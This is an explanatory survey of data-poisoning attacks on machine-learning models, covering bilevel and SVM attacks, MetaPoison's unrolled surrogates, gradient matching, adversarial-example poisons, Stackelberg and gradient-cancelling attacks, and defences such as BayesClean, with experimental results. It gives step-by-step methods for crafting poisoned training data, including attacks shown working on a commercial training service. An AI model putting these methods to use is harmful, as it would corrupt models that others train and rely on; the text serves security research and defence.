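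The derivative is valid only while every training example keeps its place on, inside or outside the margin, so Biggio and colleagues moved the poison in tiny steps and recomputed the classifier after each one. The attack can also stall if the poison moves beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, because it is then no longer a support vector and small movements have no effect on the classifier.

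Experiments with the attack used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with 100 training images per run. Each poison began as a copy of a digit from one class, labelled as the other. In the example runs, optimising one such poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting error already included the effect of the false label, so the whole increase came from changing the pixels. The optimised 7 had a straighter lower stroke, like a 1, and the 9 had a rounder lower part, like an 8.

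This is good evidence that the gradient was useful, because a mislabelled image without optimisation did far less harm. But the setting favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data and chose the poison's label. With only 100 training images and 784 pixels in each, a single example can also have an unusually large effect. Results varied a lot between runs, which the paper attributes to the small datasets. Attacking a spam filter would be harder, because users supply the labels and the attacker would have to write an actual email with the optimised features.

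### Steering a model towards chosen parameters

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended implicit differentiation to a broad class of models with bowl-shaped training losses. Their attacker wants particular parameters θ_target and prefers to change the data X₀ as little as possible. For classifiers, the attacker looks for the edited data X that minimises

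½‖θ(X) − θ_target‖² + (λ/2)‖X − X₀‖²

where λ sets the price of changing the data. There is no poison budget in the usual sense, since the attacker may alter every example a little.

In one test, the attacker edited the measurements of 1,600 wines so that an SVM would rate them almost entirely by alcohol content. The optimised edits reached the target with an effort score (the second term above) of 370, compared with 515 for a simple rule that moved each wine until the target model classified it comfortably. In another test, the attacker made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". The optimised edits had an effort score of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's counts from all the emails. Mei and Zhu measured how close the model came to its target but not how much its error rose, so these results aren't comparable with those for digits.

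Their third example is simple enough to check by hand. The data are the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to them falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants it flat. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the yearly counts yᵢ:

slope = Σ aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ = (yearᵢ − 1950) / 85,850

The derivative of the slope with respect to any count is therefore the constant aᵢ, so it predicts the effect of an edit of any size exactly. The attack that minimizes the sum of squared changes spreads the edits over the whole century, from about 5 days fewer in 1900 to 5 days more in 2000. The attack that minimizes the sum of absolute changes alters only one end of the series, adding about 170 frozen days to the year 2000. Both attacks flatten the line, but an analyst who plotted the data would notice only the second.

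### Spam, ransomware and handwritten digits

The attacks described so far targeted two-class classifiers or linear regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended poisoning to classifiers with many classes, where an attacker may want to cause any errors or only specific ones, such as classifying 8s as 3s. They computed the gradients with back-gradient optimisation, which also let them attack neural networks.

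They first tried to raise the overall error of three classifiers on two security tasks. One task was to recognise spam from the presence or absence of 54 words. The other was to recognise ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, from 400 features of a program's behaviour. The classifiers were logistic regression, Adaline (an early linear classifier) and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. They trained each classifier on 100 clean examples and up to 20 poisons.

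On the spam data, the error of the two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training examples. The small network's error rose to as much as 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The poisons also transferred between classifiers, but unevenly. Those crafted against one linear classifier harmed the other about as much, and had a smaller but still noticeable effect on the network. Poisons crafted against the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data probably have similar boundaries, so a gradient computed for one roughly approximates the gradient for the other. The network's gradient may depend on features of its boundary that a linear model lacks. In all these tests, the attacker had the victim's actual training data, and only the learning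 algorithm differed.

In the experiments on handwritten digits, the victim was a ten-class logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images. Poisons making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled its error, a much larger increase than the same number of random false labels caused. When the attacker wanted the classifier to classify 8s as 3s, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. Most of the misclassified 8s were labeled as 3s, and the other digits were largely unaffected except for a slight rise in errors on 3s.

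### Do linear models need bilevel optimisation?

Random false labels are a weak baseline. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) compared bilevel attacks on linear classifiers with a more careful heuristic. The heuristic places each poison where examples of one class are most densely packed and gives it the label of another, so the classes overlap and no straight boundary can separate them. It builds each poison as a mixture of a few real images, which reduces the search for a digit from 784 numbers to about 15. It never trains the victim's model and doesn't need the victim's training data.

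The heuristic lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier had weak regularisation, the penalty that keeps its parameters small. It was also much faster. These are the times for crafting enough poisons to make up 20% of the training set, where the photographs come from CIFAR-10:

| Victim | Bilevel attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 123–168 seconds | about 11 seconds |
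| Logistic regression, digits | 261–460 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| SVM, photographs | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 6,400–17,800 seconds | 7–9 seconds |

In a two-dimensional illustration, the heuristic put its poisons far from the location that the bilevel objective favoured. A heuristic can still beat an attack that follows the correct gradient. No heuristic can beat the true optimum of the bilevel problem on the attacker's own objective, but gradient ascent finds only a local optimum. The objective is also the loss on validation data, whereas the comparison used accuracy on test data, and higher validation loss doesn't always mean lower test accuracy.

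Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, returned to exact methods. They had an optimiser choose the poisons and the victim's parameters together, requiring the gradient of the training loss to be zero at those parameters. For logistic regression with a regularisation penalty, the gradient is zero only at the unique minimum, so this problem is equivalent to the bilevel one. A standard local solver, started from five random points, usually took less than a second in total, although the spam dataset took up to about 68 seconds. Most of the datasets had far fewer features than images do, so these times don't contradict the earlier ones.

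The damage varied widely across eight datasets. With poisons equal to 5% of the clean training set, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on spam, by 13 on forged banknotes and by 1.4 on breast cancer diagnosis. It hardly changed on stock market data, where even the clean model was right only 51% of the time. Costa and colleagues suggest that their limits on the poisons may explain some of the damage, because each feature could take any value within the range of the clean data, even if no real example combined those values.

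The spam results also show that loss can keep rising with little further fall in accuracy. As the share of poisons rose from 5% to 20%, the attacker's objective increased from about 908 to 998, but most of the fall in accuracy had already happened at 5%. The local solver cannot rule out a better attack. A second reformulation gave much tighter upper limits on the damage any attack could do, but proving that a particular attack was the best remained difficult even for these small models.

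### Trading damage against detection

An attacker who only maximises damage tends to produce poisons that look like outliers, as in the lake example. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add the risk of detection to the objective:

maximise α × damage − (1 − α) × risk

The victim model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Damage is the model's squared error on validation data. The risk of detection is low when the poisons lie about as close to the clean model's predictions as clean data normally does. The attacker weighs damage against this risk with α, caring only about damage at α = 1 and mostly about stealth at α = 0.1. The two terms can differ greatly in size, so the attack first rescales them. Without rescaling, a small change in α made the poisons jump from obvious outliers to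 ordinary-looking points.

Stealthy poisons do less harm individually, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider attacks that poison up to 45% of the training data. They argue that this is realistic when the data come from many sensors of the same make, since one vulnerability may give an attacker control of them all.

The attack differentiates backwards through 30 to 100 steps of training, the same number that the victim takes. It assumes that the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. Against linear regression on four datasets, high values of α raised error the most, but lower values made existing defences much less useful. With α = 0.1, most defences left the model worse than no defence would have.

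Many of these defences discard the examples that the current model fits worst. If there are enough poisons, they pull the model towards themselves, and clean examples start to have the larger errors. In a synthetic example, a defence called TRIM began to miss poisons when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number to remove. In the main experiments, the defences that need to be told how much data to remove discarded 40% of it, whatever the true share of poisons. This setting may have caused some of the harm these defences did.

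The paper's own defence, BayesClean, fits a linear model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects examples that lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. It can be used without knowing the number of poisons. Poisoned data are usually less consistent with one another, which increases the estimated uncertainty and makes the defence less likely to discard clean examples. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there were few poisons, and better than most of them once poisons made up more than 20–30% of the data. The attacker did not optimise against BayesClean, so the tests don't show how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

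### A first test on a convolutional network

Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a sizable network in only one experiment. It was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters, and it was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poisons to the training images raised its error slightly, but not significantly. In the same setting, ten poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons crafted against logistic regression had no effect on the network.

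The paper concludes that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", at least in this simple case and when poisons make up less than 1% of the training data, but says a proper evaluation is still needed. Its broader claim that poisoning can significantly compromise neural networks is based on the earlier tests with ten hidden units.

Several features of the attack could explain the weak result even if the network had no special resilience to poisoning. The attack used few poisons. It optimised them one at a time, in two passes, which limited how well they could work together. The gradient also came from a short training run that the algorithm could reverse only approximately.

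The same number of poisons, optimised in the same one-at-a-time way, more than doubled the error of logistic regression, so neither limitation was enough to defeat the attack by itself. They may still matter more for a network, which can often fit a few odd examples without changing its other predictions. The poisons for logistic regression had visible changes, but those for the network looked identical to the original digits. The paper suggests that networks may be sensitive to invisible changes in training images, as they are to such changes in test images. But the network's error hardly rose, so it is at least as likely that the optimisation made little progress.

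Later work suggests that the 2017 attack was weak, rather than that networks are generally immune to poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also attacked networks with two small hidden layers. They optimised poisons in batches of 120 or 252, differentiated through as many steps as the victim's training took, and allowed far larger budgets. They report substantial errors, but they changed all three features at once, and the networks were tiny. Engstrom and colleagues successfully attacked a deep image classifier, likewise combining a larger budget with joint optimisation and an exact gradient. Their attack also needed a smoother training routine, so another possible cause of the 2017 result is that the network's gradient was too erratic to follow. Separating these causes would require repeating the 2017 experiment and changing one feature at a time.

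## Experiments that unroll a few training steps

After the weak 2017 result on a convolutional network, most researchers who attacked deep networks avoided the bilevel problem and used feature collision instead. They altered a training image until a network's internal representation of it almost matched that of the target image. If the victim fine-tunes that same network, the resulting model cannot separate the two images and gives the target the poison's label. The attack fails when the victim trains from scratch, because the network develops a different representation.

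In 2020, Huang and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem with MetaPoison, an attack that unrolls two training steps. It was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks that the victim trained from scratch.

### How MetaPoison works

The attacker chooses one test image, say of a bird, and wants the victim's model to call it a dog. The poisons are photographs of dogs with small changes and the correct label. The attacker's loss, which is the negative of φ, compares the model's score for "dog" with its highest score for any other label. It falls below zero when the attack succeeds. With an epoch meaning one pass through the training data, the attack works like this:

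1. Train 24 surrogate networks on clean data and stop each after a different number of epochs, from 0 to 23.
2. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that include the poisons.
3. Measure the attacker's loss in each copy, average the 24 losses, and differentiate the average back through the two steps to the poisons.
4. Change the poisons in the direction that lowers the average, and cut back any change that exceeds the limits.
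5. Discard the copies and train the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean images. Restart any surrogate that has passed the last epoch from new random parameters.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the poisons have had 60 updates.

The staggered epochs are a substitute for following a whole training run. The victim's model trains on each poison once per epoch, with different parameters each time. The exact gradient adds up the poison's effects from all these epochs, carrying each effect forward to the end of training. MetaPoison instead samples parameters that a victim might pass through, with one surrogate model for each stage of training, and favours changes to the poisons that help the attack at every stage.

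Unrolling only a few steps misses long-term effects. A change to the parameters that helps the attack two steps later counts in full, even if the next thousand steps would undo it. The surrogates are also an imperfect sample of the victim's training. They train on clean images between updates, so they never reach the parameters of a model that has already trained on many poisoned batches. They cover only about the first 24 epochs, while the victims in these experiments trained for 200.

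The attack still worked because the poisons' small effects add up over training. In one test, the average loss across the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 updates to the poisons, then levelled off. It never fell below zero, so two training steps on the poisons were not enough to make a typical surrogate misclassify the target. Victims trained on the same poisons from start to finish often did misclassify it. The attack on these victims also kept improving up to 200 updates, long after the surrogates' loss had stopped falling, so an attacker can't judge the poisons from that loss alone.

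Poisons crafted on a single surrogate fail on new networks, so using many surrogates is essential. Success increased with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. This test changed the number of networks and the number of training stages together, so it does not show how much the staggering contributed by itself. Restarting the surrogates helped less. Across 100 victims, the success rate was 60% with restarts and 51% when every surrogate kept its original starting parameters.

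The limits on colour and pixel changes keep the poisons looking like ordinary photographs. The colour shift changes each colour the same way wherever it appears in the image, and Huang and colleagues limit the shift more tightly than the earlier work they took the method from. In a test on one target bird, the poisons still had a noticeable effect with half the usual colour shift and pixel changes of 2 levels instead of 8.

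### Success rates and transfer

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For each setting they chose ten target images and trained six victim models per target with different random seeds. With a poison budget of 1%, or 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. For birds that the attacker wanted labelled as dogs, the rate was 72% on ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier. Success dropped most between budgets of 1% and 0.1%. Some attacks still worked with five poisons, and a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. Feature collision did not work at any of these budgets.

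Except at a budget of 10%, validation accuracy hardly changed, so a victim who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

These budgets count the poisons the victim used, which were often fewer than the attacker had crafted. Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisons together and inserted subsets of different sizes. In a separate test, 500 poisons taken from a set of 5,000 worked better than a set of only 500 crafted together, so the attack does not depend on the victim collecting every poison. They suggest that the larger set may make the optimisation easier.

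Success also depended heavily on the random seed. Among 72 ResNet20 networks trained with 0.5% poisoned data and differing only in seed, the same poisons worked on some and failed on others. Results also varied widely between target images of the same class, so an attacker who cares about one particular image can't rely on the average success rate.

The poisons were fairly robust to changes in the victim's training. Huang and colleagues crafted them with one learning rate and batch size, then varied both when training the victim. They also added data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Each change made the poisons somewhat less successful.

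Transfer between architectures was less even. Poisons crafted on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poisons crafted on one of these, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. VGG13 was the only one of the three without batch normalisation, which Huang and colleagues suggest may stop poisons from overfitting to the surrogate.

They also tested the poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains an image classifier on a customer's data and hides the architecture and training settings. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a budget of 0.5%, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time and accuracy hardly changed. The true rate is uncertain because 15% of 20 models is only three. Still, the test shows that the poisons could work on a commercial system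 without the attacker knowing its training procedure. The attacker did know the rest of the training data, which would be harder to get outside an experiment.

MetaPoison can serve other goals. In one variant, altered images of birds made a model misclassify a target bird as anything else, which could help someone avoid recognition in a set of photographs. With a 10% budget, this succeeded on all 20 victims, and a similar attack with aeroplanes succeeded on 19 of 20. Attempts to reduce overall accuracy did much worse, raising the error by only a few percentage points.

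### The cost of 24 surrogates

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, expressed the cost of MetaPoison in epochs of ordinary training. Each update involves two unrolled steps and one step of clean training for every surrogate. In practice, the attacker repeats the unrolled steps on successive batches until the whole dataset has passed through, so each one costs about as much as an epoch. Backpropagation through the unrolled steps doubles the cost. With 60 updates and 24 surrogates, this gives

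3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs

They add 253 epochs for training the surrogates to their starting points, for a total of 8,893. (Stopping points from 0 to 23 add up to 276 epochs, which would make the total 8,916.) It takes about as much computation to produce one set of poisons for one target as to train 44 victims for 200 epochs each.

The computation was manageable for small images. Huang and colleagues crafted 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 in about six hours on one graphics processor. But Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

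### From one unrolled step to gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching, an attack that needs much less compute and doesn't unroll any training. One way to understand it is as a simplification of a single unrolled step.

Let m(θ) be the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is the ordinary training loss for the target image with the wrong label. Let c(θ) be the gradient from the clean training data, and q(θ, z) the gradient from the poisons z. One training step is

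θ₁ = θ₀ − η[c(θ₀) + q(θ₀, z)]

By the chain rule, the attacker's loss after this step changes with the poisons at the rate

−η · m(θ₁)ᵀ · ∂q/∂z

If the step is small, m(θ₁) is close to m(θ₀), so the attacker can use m(θ₀) instead and doesn't need to take the step. The expression becomes the derivative of −η · m(θ₀)ᵀq(θ₀, z), so the attacker lowers the loss by increasing the dot product of the two gradients. The clean data no longer affect the expression, because they entered it only through θ₁.

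The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients, which vary enormously over the course of training. Geiping and colleagues therefore divide by both lengths and match only the directions:

minimise 1 − (m · q) / (‖m‖ ‖q‖)

The quantity q is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. To minimise q, the attacker holds one trained network fixed and differentiates q with respect to the poisons' pixels.

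Gradient matching corresponds to keeping only the first term of the infinite sum for H⁻¹ used earlier to describe truncated unrolling. It ignores the curvature of the loss and how later training steps change a poison's effect. MetaPoison accounts for a little of both, because its second unrolled step includes the first step's effect on the next gradient.

Geiping and colleagues derived the method more directly. If the attacker could add the bird image to the training set with the label "dog", the model would learn that wrong label like any other. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but can alter correctly labelled images of dogs until their combined gradient resembles the one the mislabelled bird would have produced.

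They also prove that if the angle between the training gradient and m is less than 90 degrees and the learning rate is small enough, a training step on the poisoned data lowers the attacker's loss. If the angle stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin for the rest of training, the parameters approach a point where the attacker's loss is flat. This doesn't guarantee success, because the model could still classify the target correctly at that point. The theorem also assumes that the margin holds throughout the victim's training, but the attacker optimises the angle for only one set of parameters.

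Measurements on a ResNet-18, a relative of ResNet20, suggest that the alignment carries over. Early in training, the average similarity between m and the training gradient was positive with or without poisons. Later it stayed positive in the poisoned run but became negative in the clean run, where ordinary training pushed the model away from the wrong label.

### Was unrolling necessary?

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On a small convolutional network, the rates were 86% and 35%. Each figure comes from ten random pairs of poison class and target, with eight victims per pair.

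Gradient matching also made attacks on ImageNet feasible, each taking less than four GPU-hours. The attacker can download a trained network and needs only the images to be poisoned, so the computation does not grow with the rest of the dataset. Changing 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 levels per pixel succeeded 80% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. That is eight successes in ten attacks, because the ImageNet experiments used ten targets with one victim each.

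Geiping and colleagues also tried Google's service, using ImageNet and a larger pixel limit of 32. They trained five models on one poisoned dataset. The attacker's label ranked first in one model and in the top five in all of them.

These results show that a targeted attack on images doesn't need unrolling, but they don't show that unrolling is useless, because the two attacks differed in other ways. MetaPoison's settings were tuned for a pixel limit of 8, but the comparison allowed at least 16. Gradient matching took 250 updates instead of 60, restarted from eight random sets of changes, and kept the set with the best alignment. It also randomly cropped and flipped the poisons at each update to simulate data augmentation. Geiping and colleagues tested the feature-collision objectives in the same framework, where those objectives succeeded less than 4% of the time on ResNet-18. They didn't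 test the two-step objective that way, so these experiments don't show how much a second step would have added.

When victims used data augmentation, gradient matching with one surrogate network succeeded 32.5% of the time without simulated augmentation and 91% with it. Eight surrogates without simulated augmentation reached 79%, so averaging over random crops of the poisons can replace averaging over networks, with much less computation. Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions reduced success from 91% to 61%, although it worked better for very narrow networks.

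A crude gradient can be enough for a targeted attack because the attacker wants to change only one prediction and can alter hundreds of images, each with about 3,000 adjustable values in CIFAR-10. The victim trains on these images repeatedly. Even if each one pushes the model inaccurately, the pushes accumulate as long as they point roughly the right way on average. The attacker can improve that average by using many surrogates, as in MetaPoison, or by randomly distorting the poisons.

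The same reasoning suggests that the attack should weaken when the attacker wants many changes at once, and it did. With a budget of 1%, gradient matching's success rate was 90% with one target, 65% with two, and 36% with four. With 16 targets and a budget of 4%, it was 18%. The gradients for different targets point in different directions, so the poisons can't match each one as closely. MetaPoison also fits this pattern, since it did little damage to overall accuracy.

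### The same attacks under standard conditions

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, because researchers chose their own networks, limits and victims. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) measured how much these choices mattered. The researchers first recreated the original conditions of four well-known attacks, then tested all four attacks under the same rules.

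Two of the four attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, were triggerless. Convex polytope places several poisons so that a mixture of their representations matches the target's. The other two attacks were clean-label backdoors. None of the four uses a gradient through training. The benchmark also included gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, which places poisons so that the target's representation lies near the centre of theirs.

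In the main test on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change 500 images by at most 8 levels per pixel. The victims trained from scratch with standard data augmentation, and each attack was tested on 100 randomly chosen targets for each of three architectures. The attacker had access to only one of the three, ResNet-18. In a second test, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the attacker could change 250 images.

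| Attack | Recreated original conditions | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Feature collision and related attacks were designed for fine-tuning, so training from scratch is a harsh test of them. They also did worse in a fairer test, in which the victim fine-tuned a network on new data. On CIFAR-10, with the attacker's own network, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time, convex polytope 33%, and Bullseye Polytope 85%. No attack reached 10% on architectures the attacker had not seen.

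Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one condition at a time to see what caused the drop. With standard training and data augmentation, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1%. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of an older network, and to 7% when the only change was a horizontal flip of the target image. An attacker who wants to hide a real object can't control the exact photograph the model will see, so this sensitivity makes such attacks much less practical.

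The percentage of poisoned data was also a poor measure of an attack's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the percentage at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

Gradient matching was the only attack with a substantial success rate against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, for an average of 26%. Geiping and colleagues later used six surrogates on the same benchmark, two of each architecture, and raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%. Averaging over surrogates therefore still helps when the attacker is unsure of the victim's architecture, as long as the surrogates include a similar one.

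On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope scored higher than gradient matching, but with only 25 trials per attack, the difference could easily be due to chance. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison. The closest thing to a standardised result for MetaPoison is the 42.5% that Geiping and colleagues measured, well below the 72% from the original tests, which used a different network.

It is unclear how well gradient matching works today, because another test found a much higher success rate than the benchmark did. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran the attack again as a baseline for a defence. They also used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 75% of 20 trials with a pixel limit of 8, 95% with a limit of 16, and 100% with a limit of 22. The original benchmark reported 45% with the same budget and architecture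 and a pixel limit of 8. Different targets or crafting settings may explain part of the gap, and 20 trials leave a wide margin of error.

### Strong poisons from a fixed network

Gradient matching still estimates how a training step on the poisons will affect the attacker's goal. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) dropped this estimate in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They aimed to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and they assumed an attacker who can alter every training image. For example, a social media company might alter its users' photographs to make them useless as training data for anyone who scrapes them.

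They trained one network on clean data, fixed its parameters at θ*, and changed each image within a limit of 8 levels per pixel to increase that network's loss:

maximise Σ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ*)

Here δᵢ is the change to image i. The results are adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a trained network misclassify them. Researchers normally use them to fool a finished model, but Fowl and colleagues used them as training data, with their original labels. Unlike in the bilevel problem, the parameters do not depend on the poisons, so there is no gradient through training to compute or approximate.

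A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The same network reached 94.6% when trained on clean data. An attack based on gradient alignment, adapted to this goal, lowered accuracy to 53.7%, and random noise lowered it only to 90.5%. On ImageNet, a variant that pushes each class towards one other class reduced accuracy from about 66% to 1.6%, while gradient alignment reduced it to 37.6%.

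This seems to be because the changes contain real information about the wrong class. To make a fixed network classify a dog image as a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that networks associate with cats. The victim's model then learns that these patterns mean "dog", and later classifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by replacing each poison's label with the wrong class that the original network had assigned to it. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to about 76%.

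The attack is much less effective if the victim has some clean data. With 20% of CIFAR-10 left unaltered, accuracy returned to 88.2%, about the same as the 87.9% from training on the clean fifth alone. The poisoned images contributed almost nothing, but they did not undo what the network learned from the clean ones. The method is therefore suitable for protecting a whole dataset, but not for an attacker who controls only a small share of one.

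A method that ignored the victim's response to the poisons did better than one that estimated it, much as a simple heuristic matched bilevel attacks on linear classifiers. The comparison involves only the crude estimate in gradient alignment, so we can't tell from it how an accurate gradient would have done. It does show that attacks can get strong results by exploiting regularities in images and networks, without a good model of how training responds to a particular change.

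### Gradient matching in 2026

These attacks date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers have since computed exact gradients through much larger training runs. Gradient matching remains in use where exact gradients still seem to require too much computation. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies it to world models, which are networks that predict the results of an action so that a robot or other agent can plan ahead. Hu, Sun and Zheng consider it generally intractable to differentiate through a world model's training.

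The SWAAP attack has two stages. The attacker first searches for a world model that stays close to the real dynamics but would lead the agent to plan badly. The attacker then uses gradient matching to alter the fine-tuning data so that training moves the victim's model towards this harmful one. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, and the attacker changes only the next state. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's model and could change up to 500 of 5,000 records. An extra term in the objective keeps the changes about as large as the clean model's normal prediction errors.

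SWAAP's results varied widely between tasks. In a simulation of a running dog, it reduced the agent's total reward from 637 to 478, while a control attack with random changes reduced it to 607. In a simulation of a running cheetah, SWAAP reduced the reward only from 838 to 806. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the random changes did more harm than SWAAP.

Hu and colleagues also measured the effect of replacing the victim's model directly with the harmful one. In the dog simulation this reduced the reward to 270, so the poisoned data did less than half as much damage as direct replacement. Part of the gap comes from the two-stage design, which chooses the harmful model without accounting for how easily poisoned data can produce it. The strong emphasis on stealth in these tests also limited the damage, and weaker stealth settings generally caused larger drops in reward.

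## Experiments that differentiate through a whole training run

MetaPoison and gradient matching do little damage to a deep network's overall accuracy when only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. In March 2025, Engstrom and colleagues reported an attack on overall accuracy that follows the exact gradient through every step of training. By changing 2.5% of the training images, they cut a small image classifier's accuracy from about 92% to 78%. This was a large step beyond two earlier attacks on the same problem.

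### Why overall accuracy is hard to lower

An attack meant to lower a model's accuracy has to outweigh far more clean examples, which push the model towards the right answers. Deep networks also tolerate many bad examples. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added one mislabelled digit for every clean one in a training set, and the accuracy of two neural networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points.

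Some earlier successes had depended on small datasets. Lu and colleagues repeated the attack on support vector machines and the back-gradient attack with larger training sets, keeping the share of poisons at 3%, and both attacks weakened as the data grew. On the full MNIST dataset, the back-gradient attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. The attack took 2,153 hours (about three months) because it crafts poisons one at a time.

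An attacker can avoid differentiating through training by choosing poisons that raise the loss on the combined training data instead of on validation data. At a minimum of the training loss, a small movement of the parameters doesn't change that loss, so the attacker only has to compute the poisons' direct effect on it. But the attacker can then raise the loss just by adding examples that are hard to fit, without harming any other prediction. When Lu and colleagues tried this on the convolutional network, its test accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

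### The Stackelberg attack

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing poisons, and the victim responds by training on them. This is the bilevel problem under another name. The new part was the method of solving it:

1. Train the victim's classifier on clean data, and train a second network, the generator, to reproduce the images it receives.
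2. Feed the generator some training images with their labels. Its outputs are the poisons, which keep those labels.
3. Update the generator once to raise the classifier's validation loss, using the formula from implicit differentiation and conjugate gradients.
4. Train the classifier for 20 steps on the clean data and the current poisons.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then train a new classifier from scratch to measure the damage.

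One generator produces all the poisons, so the running time does not grow with the budget. The gradient is only approximate, because the formula assumes that the classifier has reached a minimum, and 20 steps are unlikely to take it there. But when Lu and colleagues left those steps out, the attack reduced logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.05 points instead of 2.79.

With poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, the Stackelberg attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison, which Lu and colleagues adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 2.1 points, and false labels alone lowered it by 0.2. The Stackelberg attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. On MNIST, it lowered the accuracy of neural networks by only 1.1 to 1.5 points.

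### Gradient Cancelling

A year later, the same researchers avoided the bilevel problem. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first choose a bad model, then look for data that would make training stop at that model. They get the bad model by taking a network trained on clean data and directly changing its parameters to make it less accurate, within a limit on the size of the change. This step needs no poisons or retraining.

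Call the bad model's parameters θ′. The attacker holds them fixed and adjusts the poisons z to minimise

½ ‖ g(clean) + ε · g(z) ‖²

Here g is the average gradient of the loss at θ′, and ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. If the expression reaches zero, the two gradients cancel and θ′ is a stationary point, where gradient descent does not move. Since θ′ does not depend on the poisons, the attacker does not have to compute how training responds to them. Gradient matching has the same advantage, but it usually matches only the gradients' directions, while cancellation also requires the right length.

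The one-parameter model from earlier shows why a small budget makes this difficult. Suppose every clean label is 1 and the attacker wants θ to end at 2. Each clean example then has a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1 at that point. If there are as many poisons as clean examples, a poison label of 3 gives a gradient of −1, which cancels the clean one. With only three poisons per hundred clean examples, each poison needs a gradient of about −33, which requires a label of about 35. When Lu and colleagues attacked a linear regression, their poisons also lay farther from the clean data as the budget shrank.

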